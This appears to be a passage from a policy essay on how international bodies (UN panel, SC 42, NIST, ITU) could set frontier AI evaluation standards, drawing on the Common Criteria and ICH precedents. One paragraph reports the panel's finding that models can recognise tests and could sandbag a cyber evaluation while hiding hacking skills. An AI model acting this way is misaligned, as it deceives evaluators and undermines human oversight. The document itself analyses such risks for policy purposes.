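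These differences will matter when someone has to draft a standard. A common test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would suit Guterres, and it would also suit Metzger if buyers everywhere accepted the result. It would do little for Mottley, because her government would learn that a model was dangerous but still have no way to switch it off.

### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the science of AI without prescribing policy, as CADE notes. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and may cover only civilian AI. They include two scientists from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia, Iran and India. The preliminary report, released in July 2026, reflects their "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

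The panel's first main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. On GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, the best score rose from 36 percent in 2023 to around 95 percent. A test with scores that high can hardly distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models can also memorise published answers during training, which makes them look more able than they are.

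The opposite error, underestimating what a model can do, is more worrying. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and some can mislead people about their abilities. A model that can do both could deliberately do badly on a cyber test and keep its hacking skills for later. AI agents are even harder to test because they use tools over long tasks and can affect one another.

As remedies, the panel recommends tests in which a model has to carry out a task in a working environment, methods for studying what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It also wants testers to examine the whole system that people use, including its tools, not just the model. It adds that few organisations have invested enough to build such tests.

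The Network's guidance covers some of the same problems, such as leaked answers and tests that have become too easy, but it also includes instructions for handling them, such as keeping some tasks unseen until the final run. The United Nations panel gives no such instructions. It did not run tests itself and took its benchmark scores from the research group Epoch AI and the company Scale AI.

The panel can make test methods easier to negotiate, although it does not write them. Scientists from rival countries have accepted the same account of what is wrong with current tests, and their governments would find that account hard to dispute. The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Member states could ask it to review evaluation methods every year, which would help countries that have no institute to do this.

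### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments in which companies, scientists and civil society also take part. The first was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting dedicated to the subject. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty. The second will take place in New York in May 2027, according to UN text in beSpacific's *UN*.

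According to Oweke, the Dialogue's summaries feed into consultations between governments, which in turn feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the panel and the Dialogue. The review should happen between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on a legal instrument, or close down the UN's AI work.

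The review ends in August 2028, 25 months after the Geneva meeting, and any treaty talks would begin only after that. This is a long wait in this field. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would be about twelve times as long by the end of the review (2^(25/7) ≈ 12).

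In the meantime, governments can use the Dialogue to tell test writers what importing countries need. If twenty governments said in New York that their main worry was fraud in local languages, SC 42 or the Network would have a much better idea of which tests to write next. Governments could also use the Dialogue to ask developers publicly why their safety results cover only a few languages, and neither step would require a treaty.

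### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal to companies and governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the Dutch government published the text the next day, and 21 countries had signed by then.

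Stanciuc describes the statement as a call for mandatory testing before release, but it does not call on any government to legislate. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. A company could later drop tests that it imposes on itself. The statement also says governments should "further develop and coordinate common standards" and make sure that every region has access to evaluation it can trust.

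The leaders' boldest request is for UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. "Enable" could mean anything from sending the institution's own inspectors to AI companies to only publishing a procedure for national institutes to follow.

Agreeing on a threshold is harder. If governments wanted to meet whenever a model solved 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, they would first have to agree on which tasks to use, whether safeguards should be on or off, and who had to report the result. The call specifies none of this, so the institution would still have most of its work to do when it started.

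The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. A limited group was therefore asking for a universal institution, though someone has to propose such a body before everyone can join it. Most of the signatories import their frontier models, so they would gain oversight of other countries' companies and give up very little of their own freedom. The United States and China would gain little oversight and give up much more freedom.

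The absence of the others is harder to interpret. Stanciuc notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. Many governments don't see a choice between small and universal venues. Of the six governments on the first list for the Paris declaration, all but France had already signed the September call, as had half of the Network's ten members.

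### The November call

Guterres took up the idea on 23 November, at an AI safety summit the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. He asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, countries would agree on safety measures, standards and testing methods, and set minimum transparency rules. Independent evaluators would check the most advanced models, and countries that could not do all this alone would get help.

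He wanted states to develop the framework within a year. He repeated the request for common evaluation methods at the Security Council the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year is very little time to agree on a text when talks have not begun. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading. The New York meeting in May is the only Global Dialogue due before the deadline, and the review of the compact will barely have started by then.

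The deadline would be more realistic if governments left the test methods to other bodies. The framework could require developers to test for cyber misuse using the methods in a document from SC 42 or the Network, much as EU law refers to standards. The requirement would have the UN's authority, and specialists could update the methods without reopening the political agreement. Governments would still have to settle who checks the results, and they are likely to fight over that.

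The Bridgetown summit's own document was mostly about money. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. These proposals are closer to what Mottley was asking for than to a common test, and poorer countries may well make them a condition of supporting one.

### Whether 193 states can agree

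Critics of the UN can quote Annalena Baerbock, who told the AI for Good summit while she was president of the General Assembly that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible".

The panel is a partial answer to this. The General Assembly agreed on a mandate and appointed 40 people, who then agreed on the science, so the Assembly itself never had to agree on whether models can recognise a test. Governments could handle test methods the same way, deciding who writes them and who pays while leaving the scoring rules to specialists. This would not work for thresholds, because no expert committee can decide for 193 governments how much risk to accept.

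Most of the UN's 193 member states have no frontier AI developer. The agreement that matters most is between the United States and China, and the US government has already rejected global governance of AI. The General Assembly could pass a framework over American objections, but its resolutions are generally recommendations, and the votes of a hundred countries that import AI would not get testers into American laboratories. A universal body has no advantage over a small group on this point, because either would have to persuade the same two governments.

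Importing countries have some power as customers. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that market access should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris declaration, which 18 heads of state and government had signed by then. An AI company could afford to lose its sales in Barbados, but it would find it much harder to ignore a hundred countries that all asked for the same test results before buying anything. A universal body is a natural place to organise this, and the agreement would not need the vote of the United States or China. But it would work only if the buyers kept to it, and each would be tempted to break it when a better model came out.

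### Staff and access to models

The UN also has no laboratory for testing frontier models, and Oweke mentions that it is short of money for its existing development and humanitarian work. Staffing is probably the easier part, because a UN institution could commission tests from national institutes, perhaps asking two from different regions to test the same model, and employ a small team to compare the results.

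Getting access to models is harder. A tester who can only send questions to a model learns less than one who can examine its internal workings, and the panel points out that independent checks of this kind on closed models require giving trusted evaluators deeper access. It also expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. The US government put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 and might well object to an international team studying the internal workings of such a model.

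The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that a body with broad membership can get experts into very sensitive places. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites because governments signed agreements to let them in. For AI, similar agreements would have to come first, and the two governments whose consent matters most did not sign the September call.

Some useful testing needs no special access. A tester with fluent speakers, a doctor and an ordinary account can find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya. The panel's brief on capacity building, released the day before the Bridgetown summit, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where they "fall short or are unsafe". More than a thousand languages already have the foundations for this kind of work. The UN could help countries share the tasks and publish the results now, without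 waiting for a treaty or permission to look inside a model.

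## The case for starting small and widening later

Under a third position, small groups and universal bodies do different jobs. A few capable governments draft a test method, try it on real models and fix what goes wrong. They then submit the draft to a body such as SC 42, where every country can propose changes and vote. Supporters hope the small group will produce a working draft quickly and the larger body will help it gain worldwide acceptance.

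The obvious danger in starting small is that countries joining later will have little influence over the standard. By the time they see the text, the small group has decided what to measure and companies may have built software around it, so anyone who objects has to argue for changing something that already works. A fair test of the case for starting small is whether past small groups have admitted other countries, and how much those newcomers could still change.

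Starting small also leaves open which group to start with. Kerry and colleagues describe building coalitions outward from a core in "concentric circles", but they don't assume the core must consist of friendly countries. For limits on military AI, they would start with the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without those two.

### Three possible memberships

The 2024 policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI. The first is the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in May 2024. The second is the United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories. The third is the membership of SC 42.

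The brief rates each group on three criteria. Responsiveness means keeping up with changes in AI. Legitimacy means that many kinds of people take part and that the relevant countries endorse the result. Expertise means having enough technical skill to write a standard that testers can use.

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Management processes; testing, performance and measurement |
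| United States and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive (SC 42) | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces between systems |

These ratings are judgements, and some have much better support than others. The brief gives reasons for rating SC 42's responsiveness as low, such as the usual five years between revisions of a standard, though it concedes that a committee can start a revision at any time. It bases SC 42's high legitimacy rating on ISO's reputation and the active participation of countries such as Brazil and India. It rates the US–China group's responsiveness as medium by weighing the two countries' shared interest in avoiding a dangerous race against China's likely reluctance to join a forum full of American allies.

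The brief gives little support for its claim that the Seoul group is highly responsive. It predicts that a few like-minded countries will work fast, but gives no example of such a group writing a standard quickly.

Its low legitimacy rating is stranger, because the brief says only that exclusivity "might slightly decrease" legitimacy, and adds that the institutes' standing might increase it. The US–China group gets a better rating even though the brief says it would leave out most other countries, companies and civil society. The brief's main reason is that a standard backed by both AI powers would probably spread, which has more to do with influence than legitimacy.

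SC 42's low rating for expertise is also doubtful. The brief rates it low because national standards bodies are generalists, but these bodies can send outside specialists to do the drafting. The brief credits the United States and China with high expertise partly because so many of their experts know the work of ISO, IEC and the ITU, and those same experts can sit in SC 42.

If the gap in expertise is smaller than the table suggests, the case for drafting within the Seoul group depends mainly on speed, for which the brief has the least evidence.

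The brief proposes that all three groups work at the same time, with the AI institutes keeping them consistent, so governments would not have to choose one. It mentions in a single sentence that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42, without explaining how. The US standards agency is now trying something similar on its own.

### From an American draft to SC 42

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project called Zero Drafts. A zero draft is a nearly complete proposal for a standard, written before the formal process begins. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the NIST official who leads this work, gives the last step as submitting the text to a standards body "at an advanced stage".

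NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes how its text could become an international standard. NIST will give the draft to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI must then propose it as a new project, and SC 42 must accept the proposal. After that, the usual consensus process decides what happens to the text, and NIST expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor".

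NIST's offer to other countries is fairly generous, since it gives up control of its draft, but it still chooses the topic, structure and definitions. By the time a foreign delegation in SC 42 first votes on the text, American companies and experts will have been discussing it for a year or more. Foreign institutes can reduce this disadvantage by commenting early, since NIST invites input by email at each stage.

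The small stage has not been quick so far. NIST's draft on documenting AI models and datasets came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) says NIST will also submit this draft to INCITS/AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. The testing document was still an outline at the end of July, a year after NIST published that outline. One agency in one country has therefore needed more than a year to reach the point where work at SC 42 can start.

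The testing draft will also be very general. NIST plans a framework that defines terms and helps organisations choose a suitable kind of test. It avoids technical detail because the field is "developing too rapidly". In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose AI. It strongly supported sending the result to SC 42 so that testing practices would fit together across countries.

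NIST gives more practical advice in its own publications. One, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. Another, a draft, covers uplift studies, which the Network's guidance leaves out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft for comment from 24 November to 22 February.

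This division of labour makes sense because definitions can stay useful even if a committee is slow to approve them, while detailed instructions for testing a particular kind of model may be outdated by then. But it means that the documents now passing from small groups to universal bodies are the ones testers need least urgently.

### Linking the documents that already exist

Some proposals would keep existing standards and codes in place and connect them. At the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, participants proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports. Small coalitions would develop common standards for particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes, and other countries could adopt them. The UN would connect these efforts without becoming a regulator.

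Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" as a first target for 2027. It consists of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that work across borders, and evaluation methods in several languages. Governments could agree on most of this without settling how much risk to accept. The evaluation methods would take the most work, because someone has to write the tests in each language and check them.

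Chatham House grants that this process could not bind the United States or China. It expects the benefits to go mainly to other countries, whose developers could show that they meet several sets of rules without paying for a separate certification for each.

Participants in the policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised discussed a similar idea, "anchors and hooks". An anchor is a document that others build on, such as the OECD's AI principles, and a hook connects a later document to it. Participants wanted maps between documents, so that a company following one could see how far it already satisfied ISO/IEC 42001 or the Hiroshima code. They also worried about "anchor inflation", since calling every document foundational would leave nothing to organise the rest around.

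A map like this could save companies a lot of paperwork, but it can't supply a test method that none of the documents contains. If two codes both call for "appropriate testing", a map will show that they agree without showing how to do the testing.

### Computer security: a shared text and a smaller circle of trust

Governments have already extended one evaluation standard from a small group of countries to the whole world. In the early 1980s the US National Security Agency wrote the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging whether a computer system was secure. Four European countries published their own criteria in 1991, and Canada did the same in 1993. Companies selling in several of these markets faced repeated evaluations of the same product.

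ISO had begun work on an international version in 1990. In June 1993 seven agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to merge their criteria into a single text, the Common Criteria. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998) reports that these agencies did nearly all the work. But they sent early versions to the ISO working group, whose experts influenced later ones, and from 1994 the group adopted the texts as its own working drafts.

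The agencies finished version 1.0 in January 1996, and ISO circulated it in April. They then tried it out on real products, held a public review and revised it extensively before version 2.0 came out in April 1998. On 26 October that year, the ISO subcommittee on security accepted it with "minor editorial changes", according to Troy in *Common Criteria News*. It became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

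The small group and ISO worked side by side for most of the drafting, so ISO's other members had years to react before the final vote. This is often left out of accounts, which say that a few Western governments wrote the standard and ISO approved it. Even with this overlap, the work took more than five years, although the agencies started with a decade of experience in evaluating products.

The Common Criteria contain a catalogue of security requirements, from which a group of buyers, such as banks, can choose the ones it wants in a firewall. The resulting list is called a protection profile. A manufacturer states what its own firewall does, an accredited laboratory checks this, and a government authority reviews the laboratory's work. Seven levels indicate how thorough the check was, so a level 4 certificate means a deeper examination than level 2, but not necessarily a safer firewall.

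Any country can use the Common Criteria, but accepting another country's certificates requires a separate agreement. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first such agreement on 5 October 1998. The Netherlands did not sign then because its evaluation programme was not ready. A new arrangement followed in May 2000 and had 26 members by 2012, according to Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria History*. Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* records 28 members in June 2017 and 36 in August 2025, when Cyprus joined.

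Half of the 36 Common Criteria members can issue certificates that the others accept, and the other half only accept them. The issuers listed on the Common Criteria Portal include India, Malaysia and Qatar, so the founders have shared real authority. Poland only accepted certificates when it joined in 2018, and it started issuing them in 2023.

In 2014 the members narrowed what they recognised. The old arrangement covered certificates up to level 4. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, a certificate at level 3 or above now counts only as level 2 unless the product meets a "collaborative protection profile". This is a list of requirements for one type of product, written by an international group that the members have endorsed. If a German laboratory checks a firewall to level 4 without such a profile, the other members have to recognise the certificate only at level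 2.

One possible reason is that a larger group could trust its members less. The Portal's history gives a different one, which is that in September 2012 the members wanted governments, manufacturers and laboratories to write profiles together, so that several countries could use the same profile when buying products. Both explanations could be true, because a deep examination leaves more to the laboratory's judgement, and a shared profile replaces some of that judgement with checks that everyone has agreed on.

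China is not a member of the recognition arrangement, but it uses the text. Code of China's *GB/T 18336.2-2024* (2024) marks the first part of China's national standard as identical to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 15408. The current version took effect on 1 November 2024, according to Code of China's *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (2024). A Chinese manufacturer can still get a certificate that the 36 members accept, but only from abroad. Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation* describes a laboratory in Shanghai that helps clients with the preparatory work, while the official certification takes place in Spain.

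### Medicines: a small group that opened its doors

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on the evidence that companies should give regulators about a medicine's safety, quality and effects. Regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it with the drug industry in 1990. They kept writing the guidelines themselves instead of handing them to ISO, as the Common Criteria agencies did with theirs. Much later, the ICH let other regulators join.

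The ICH stayed small for 25 years, although the Canadian and Swiss regulators also took part. By May 2016 it had more than 80 guidelines, according to *ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016). The reform came on 23 October 2015, when the ICH became an association under Swiss law and, as *ICH announces organisational changes* reports, invited regulators from around the world to join.

The ICH then grew quickly. In June 2016 it added 14 observers, after adding five the previous December (Brennan, 2016, *ICH Adds 14 New Observers, Adopts New Guidelines at Lisbon Meeting*). Pink Sheet's *ICH* lists India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea among the new observers. China's regulator became a full member in June 2017 and won a seat on the management committee a year later.

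Nigeria and South Africa became members of the ICH in November 2025. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Some members are industry associations, so fewer than 25 are regulators.

SBE News (2025) reports that regulators applying to join the council must already follow three core guidelines, which cover how long medicines keep, how their active ingredients are made, and how clinical trials are run. EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* notes that member regulators are expected to implement the guidelines they adopt.

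### What AI evaluation has in common with these cases

Both groups had a fairly stable subject. A drug tablet breaks down in heat and humidity much as it did in 1990, so a guideline on testing this stays useful for a long time. Computer attacks change faster, but the Common Criteria put general requirements in the international standard and left the details for each type of product to the protection profiles.

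Some parts of AI evaluation go out of date faster than others. The Network's advice to keep some tasks unseen until the final run could remain useful for many years, while a set of hacking tasks may be too easy within months. Under a sensible version of the third position, the general method would therefore go to SC 42, and a smaller group would replace the tasks. NIST's plans already tend toward this arrangement.

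The United Kingdom's experience suggests that certificates may not suit fast-moving technology. The country was a founding member of the Common Criteria arrangement, but it stopped issuing certificates in October 2019, although it still accepts those issued by other members. Its cybersecurity agency said that evaluating individual products had become less relevant because security also depends on good design, awareness of threats and quick responses. Certificates under the arrangement normally stay on the active list for five years. Few buyers would want to rely on a five-year-old test of an AI model, especially if the developer had updated the model since.

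The members of both groups also had a commercial reason to cooperate. A company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine in any large market, so following one set of guidelines for several regulators saves a lot of money. Makers of security products could use one certificate to sell to several governments. Most AI developers, however, can sell a model in most countries without passing anyone's test, so a voluntary common test saves them very little.

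This is probably the biggest difference between AI and the two precedents, but governments could change it by using their power as customers. The reward would have to last, though. When the British agency gave up certification, it cited weak demand from buyers and developers, as well as the limits of product evaluation.

The third thing that helped was a clear way for newcomers to join. The ICH is good evidence for this. In 2015 its entry rules changed a lot while its subject and commercial rewards changed little, and it gained about twenty observers within nine months. Some might have wanted to join anyway as their drug industries grew, but they would still have needed a way to do so.

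The 1998 Common Criteria agreement was open from the start to any evaluation authority that met its technical conditions, and the later arrangement let countries without laboratories join by accepting certificates. The Network, which is still invitation-only, could copy these two levels of membership. One would be for countries that run tests, and the other, which would suit most of the world, would be for countries that want to use the results.

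### How much latecomers could change

Newcomers to the ICH inherited more than 80 guidelines and could not reopen them all. They gained more influence over revisions and new topics, because members send experts to the groups that write the guidelines. China's seat on the management committee also gave it a say in which topics the ICH took up. The founders still have the advantage, since their seats on that committee are permanent while later members must be elected.

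Countries that joined the Common Criteria later had a say in its largest change since 1998, which altered how members recognised certificates. Twenty of the 26 members in 2012 were not among the six countries that wrote the original text, and the committee that agreed on the new direction represented the whole membership. But the basic structure, with its catalogue of requirements and levels of thoroughness, is still recognisably the one the six countries designed.

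In both cases, latecomers mostly accepted the foundations and helped to change what came later. They might have more influence in AI evaluation, because its tests become outdated so quickly. If a country joins two years late, many of the original tasks will need replacing, and it can propose new ones in its own language or about its own kinds of fraud. It will find it harder to change the definition of a dangerous ability, or the rule on whether to test with safeguards off. Supporters of the third position should bring outsiders in while the small group is still writing those parts, as the Common Criteria agencies did with ISO's experts.

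China's choices on medicines and computer security give some idea of what it might do about AI evaluation standards. It joined the medicines group as a full member, but in computer security it adopted the text and stayed outside the recognition arrangement. Sharing rules for drug trials reveals few state secrets, but a deep security evaluation can involve a product's design and source code, and some of the agencies that founded the arrangement were close to their countries' intelligence services.

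Tests of whether a model can attack a computer network look more like the second case. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American institute takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". That will not help the institute win support from China's delegates when they read its draft in SC 42. They could still vote for it, since China adopted security criteria that the National Security Agency had helped to write. The more likely result is a common method that Chinese testers use on Chinese models at home, but nobody abroad promises to accept their results.

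## Whether universal standards bodies are too slow

Supporters of small coalitions often argue that universal bodies cannot keep up with AI, and they are partly right. If SC 42 spends three years agreeing on a test, they say, the test will suit models that nobody uses any more. But voting takes up only a small part of that time, and the delay harms some kinds of standard much more than others.

### From proposal to published standard

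ISO and IEC changed their procedures on 5 October 2026. In a letter to its committees, ISO (2026) explained that one set of rules would replace the separate ones that the two organisations and their joint committee had used. Under the new ISO/IEC rules, a full International Standard goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Experts explore an idea | Up to 24 months | A formal proposal |
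| Proposal | The committee's voting members decide whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides | Two-thirds of votes, and at least five members that supply experts |
| Working draft | A working group writes the text | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | All the committee's members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national standards bodies can vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the voting members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
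| Final approval | The same bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as for enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | |

The enquiry vote is harder to pass than "two-thirds" suggests. Suppose all 49 of SC 42's voting members vote on a draft and no other country does. Two-thirds would be 33 votes, but 13 votes against are already more than a quarter, so the draft really needs 37. (Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments.)

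This is still a long way from unanimity. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair has to try to resolve serious objections, but the objector has no veto. The earlier calculation about unanimous agreement therefore doesn't apply to SC 42.

With the usual periods and a single committee draft, members have 38 weeks to vote and comment (12 + 8 + 12 + 6). The rest of the time is spent writing the text, answering comments and preparing the next version. The chair can leave out the committee draft, and a text that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. With both shortcuts and an eight-week vote on the proposal, the formal steps take 26 weeks, plus however long the experts need to write the draft.

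Under the stricter new rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that doesn't reach final approval within 36 months of entering the work programme. They also cancel a full standard that hasn't reached enquiry by month 30. The committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Time spent on trials in which several laboratories run the same test does not count towards the limit. This could help with AI standards, since institutes would want to try a method on real models before voting on it.

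Even with the deadline, a project that used the whole preliminary stage, the extension and all the time allowed at the end could take more than six and a half years.

A long-time member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security warns in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* that the deadline may also lead committees to publish less mature standards because they run out of time to settle comments. The same writer expects some countries to delay projects on purpose. A government that disliked a test for dangerous abilities could raise one side issue after another until the deadline passed. A firm chair could stop some of this by declaring consensus over the government's objections, but only if most of the other members already agreed on the text.

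### Shorter routes

For a subject that is still developing, SC 42 can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full International Standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements but skips the enquiry stage. After the proposal and drafting, it needs approval from two-thirds of the voting members in a single eight-week vote. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so it can only describe how people test AI.

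The quickest route is a Publicly Available Specification, which is meant for urgent market needs. SC 42 can use it to adopt a document that another organisation has already published. The chair alone can start the eight-week vote, which needs only a simple majority to pass. The specification lasts at most six years, and the committee must then convert it into another kind of document or let it lapse.

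In principle, this route would suit the Network's guidance on test methods. If the Network offered the text, SC 42 could approve it about two months after the chair started the vote. Countries outside the Network would have little influence on the content, though, because anything beyond an editorial change requires another vote. They could accept or reject the text, whereas supporters of universal bodies want countries to write standards together.

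A new process for adopting outside documents as full standards has also been available since October. The committee must first recognise the outside organisation in an eight-week vote. A four-week vote then decides whether to consider its document, and the 12-week enquiry follows. Publication takes another six weeks, for a total of 30 weeks, or about seven months. But if the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, and the document can continue only through the ordinary stages.

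Through these routes, a universal body can approve a finished text in months if its members are largely satisfied with it as written, which weakens the complaint that its procedures are too slow.

### SC 42's documents on testing AI

SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Four of its parts are Technical Specifications, so SC 42 has already chosen one of the shorter routes to publication for them.

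ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2, a 34-page overview of AI testing, in November 2025. It describes how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI, starting from the system's risks. A company with a medical chatbot would first identify risks such as dangerous advice, then choose tests to match.

Part 3, which covers ways of checking a system that complement ordinary testing, has been much slower. SC 42 registered the work in November 2022 under a different number, according to a project record from ISO/IEC (2022). The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) went to an eight-week vote 32 months later, on 18 July 2025, and returned to the committee in October. A second draft was ready for formal approval on 6 February 2026, as ISO/IEC (2026) records, and a catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2026) still listed it in August.

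The first vote on Part 3 therefore took eight weeks out of nearly three years. The new deadline would not have cancelled the project either, since the draft reached its vote before month 36. The rules penalize committees that reach the final vote late, but they don't guarantee that the text will pass.

The draft of Part 3 also contains material that will become outdated at very different speeds. One section explains how to prove that a neural network has a certain property. Suppose a company wants to show that its image classifier will still recognise a photo of a dog if the photo is slightly darker. It writes the network and the range of permitted photos as mathematical constraints, adds the condition that the classifier's answer is wrong, and runs a program to search for a solution. If no solution exists, the company has proved the property for every photo in that range, including those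 it never tested.

This method is hard to use on large networks, as noted in the draft, but its logic will be as sound in ten years as it is now. The draft also has an annex on benchmarking and includes HELM, a framework for comparing language models, in its list of abbreviations. Stanford researchers published HELM in November 2022, the month SC 42 registered the project. A reader in 2026 can still learn from HELM's approach, but its original tasks are a poor guide to how current models differ.

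Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find ways to make it fail. Its scope includes identifying risks and possible attacks, then planning and carrying out the assessment (ISO/IEC, 2025). SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025, and 16 months later its project page still showed it at an early stage (ISO/IEC, 2025). Many AI developers already do red teaming without the common guidance that Part 7 should provide.

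Part 8 would cover chatbots and other systems that answer written prompts with text. The ISO/IEC proposal describes how to assess the quality and safety of these systems, interpret the results and document the work. Part 8 builds on Part 7, on red teaming, so a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8.

SC 42 is also developing a full International Standard on statistical methods for measuring the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they cope with changes in their inputs. The draft reached the enquiry stage in February 2026, according to *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), published by BSI, the British standards body.

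None of these documents provides a test of whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack. Part 7 would help testers attack an AI system, not find out what damage the system could do to others. The lack of such tests is harder to excuse than the slow pace, but the two are related, because a committee that needs years to write a general document has little reason to start on tests that may be obsolete in months.

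SC 42's record suggests that members spend most of their time trying to agree on a text, and faster ballots would help very little with that. Agreement may also be getting harder. Philippe Metzger of the IEC told Stokel-Walker that in a more fragmented world "it's much more difficult to reach consensus".

### The ITU's quicker benchmark

The ITU has shown that a universal body can work much faster. It registered its project on benchmarking foundation models on 19 June 2024. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), numbered F.748.44, was approved on 16 March 2025, less than nine months later.

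The ITU approved F.748.44 through its "alternative approval process", which is for technical documents without regulatory implications. A group of specialists gives its "consent" to a draft, and ITU members then have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial problem, the Recommendation takes effect. Otherwise, the specialists revise the text and members normally get another three weeks. Member governments don't all have to vote. According to the ITU record, the specialists gave consent to F.748.44 on 24 January 2025, so it took about seven weeks to go from consent to approval.

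F.748.44 covers the datasets, methods and tools for testing a model. The ITU's contents page lists six things to assess: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Testers can use automated scoring or human judges, and an appendix gives examples of benchmark tests. The ITU expects the document to help companies improve their models and help buyers choose between them.

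These aims are reasonable, but they differ from those of a frontier safety test. None of the headings in F.748.44 mentions dangerous abilities, safeguards or capability elicitation. A model could score highly on knowledge and reasoning because it was good at medicine or because it had the skills needed for hacking, and a buyer couldn't tell which from the overall score.

The most serious doubt about F.748.44 is whether it is rigorous. Two laboratories that follow a rigorous benchmark should get similar results and know how much of any difference is due to chance. That requires detailed rules on how many times to run each task, which tools the model may use, and how to report uncertainty. The headings of F.748.44 name broad abilities, but none is devoted to uncertainty or to repeating a test. Members can approve a document without ever trying to use it, so quick approval is no substitute for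 a trial in which several laboratories test the same model.

The ITU also worked in a slightly odd order. F.748.77, a more general framework for assessing foundation models, came nine months after the benchmark. According to the ITU record, specialists consented to the framework on 17 October 2025 and it was approved on 14 December. It sets out the overall workflow and the dimensions of an assessment, which most people would want to settle before writing a particular benchmark.

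F.748.44 was quick to write partly because it left much of the difficult work for later. In July 2026, 16 months after the ITU adopted the Recommendation, the Chinese-led effort to turn it into a working test system was still going on, and its backers had just launched an international initiative to develop it further.

### Europe's missed deadline

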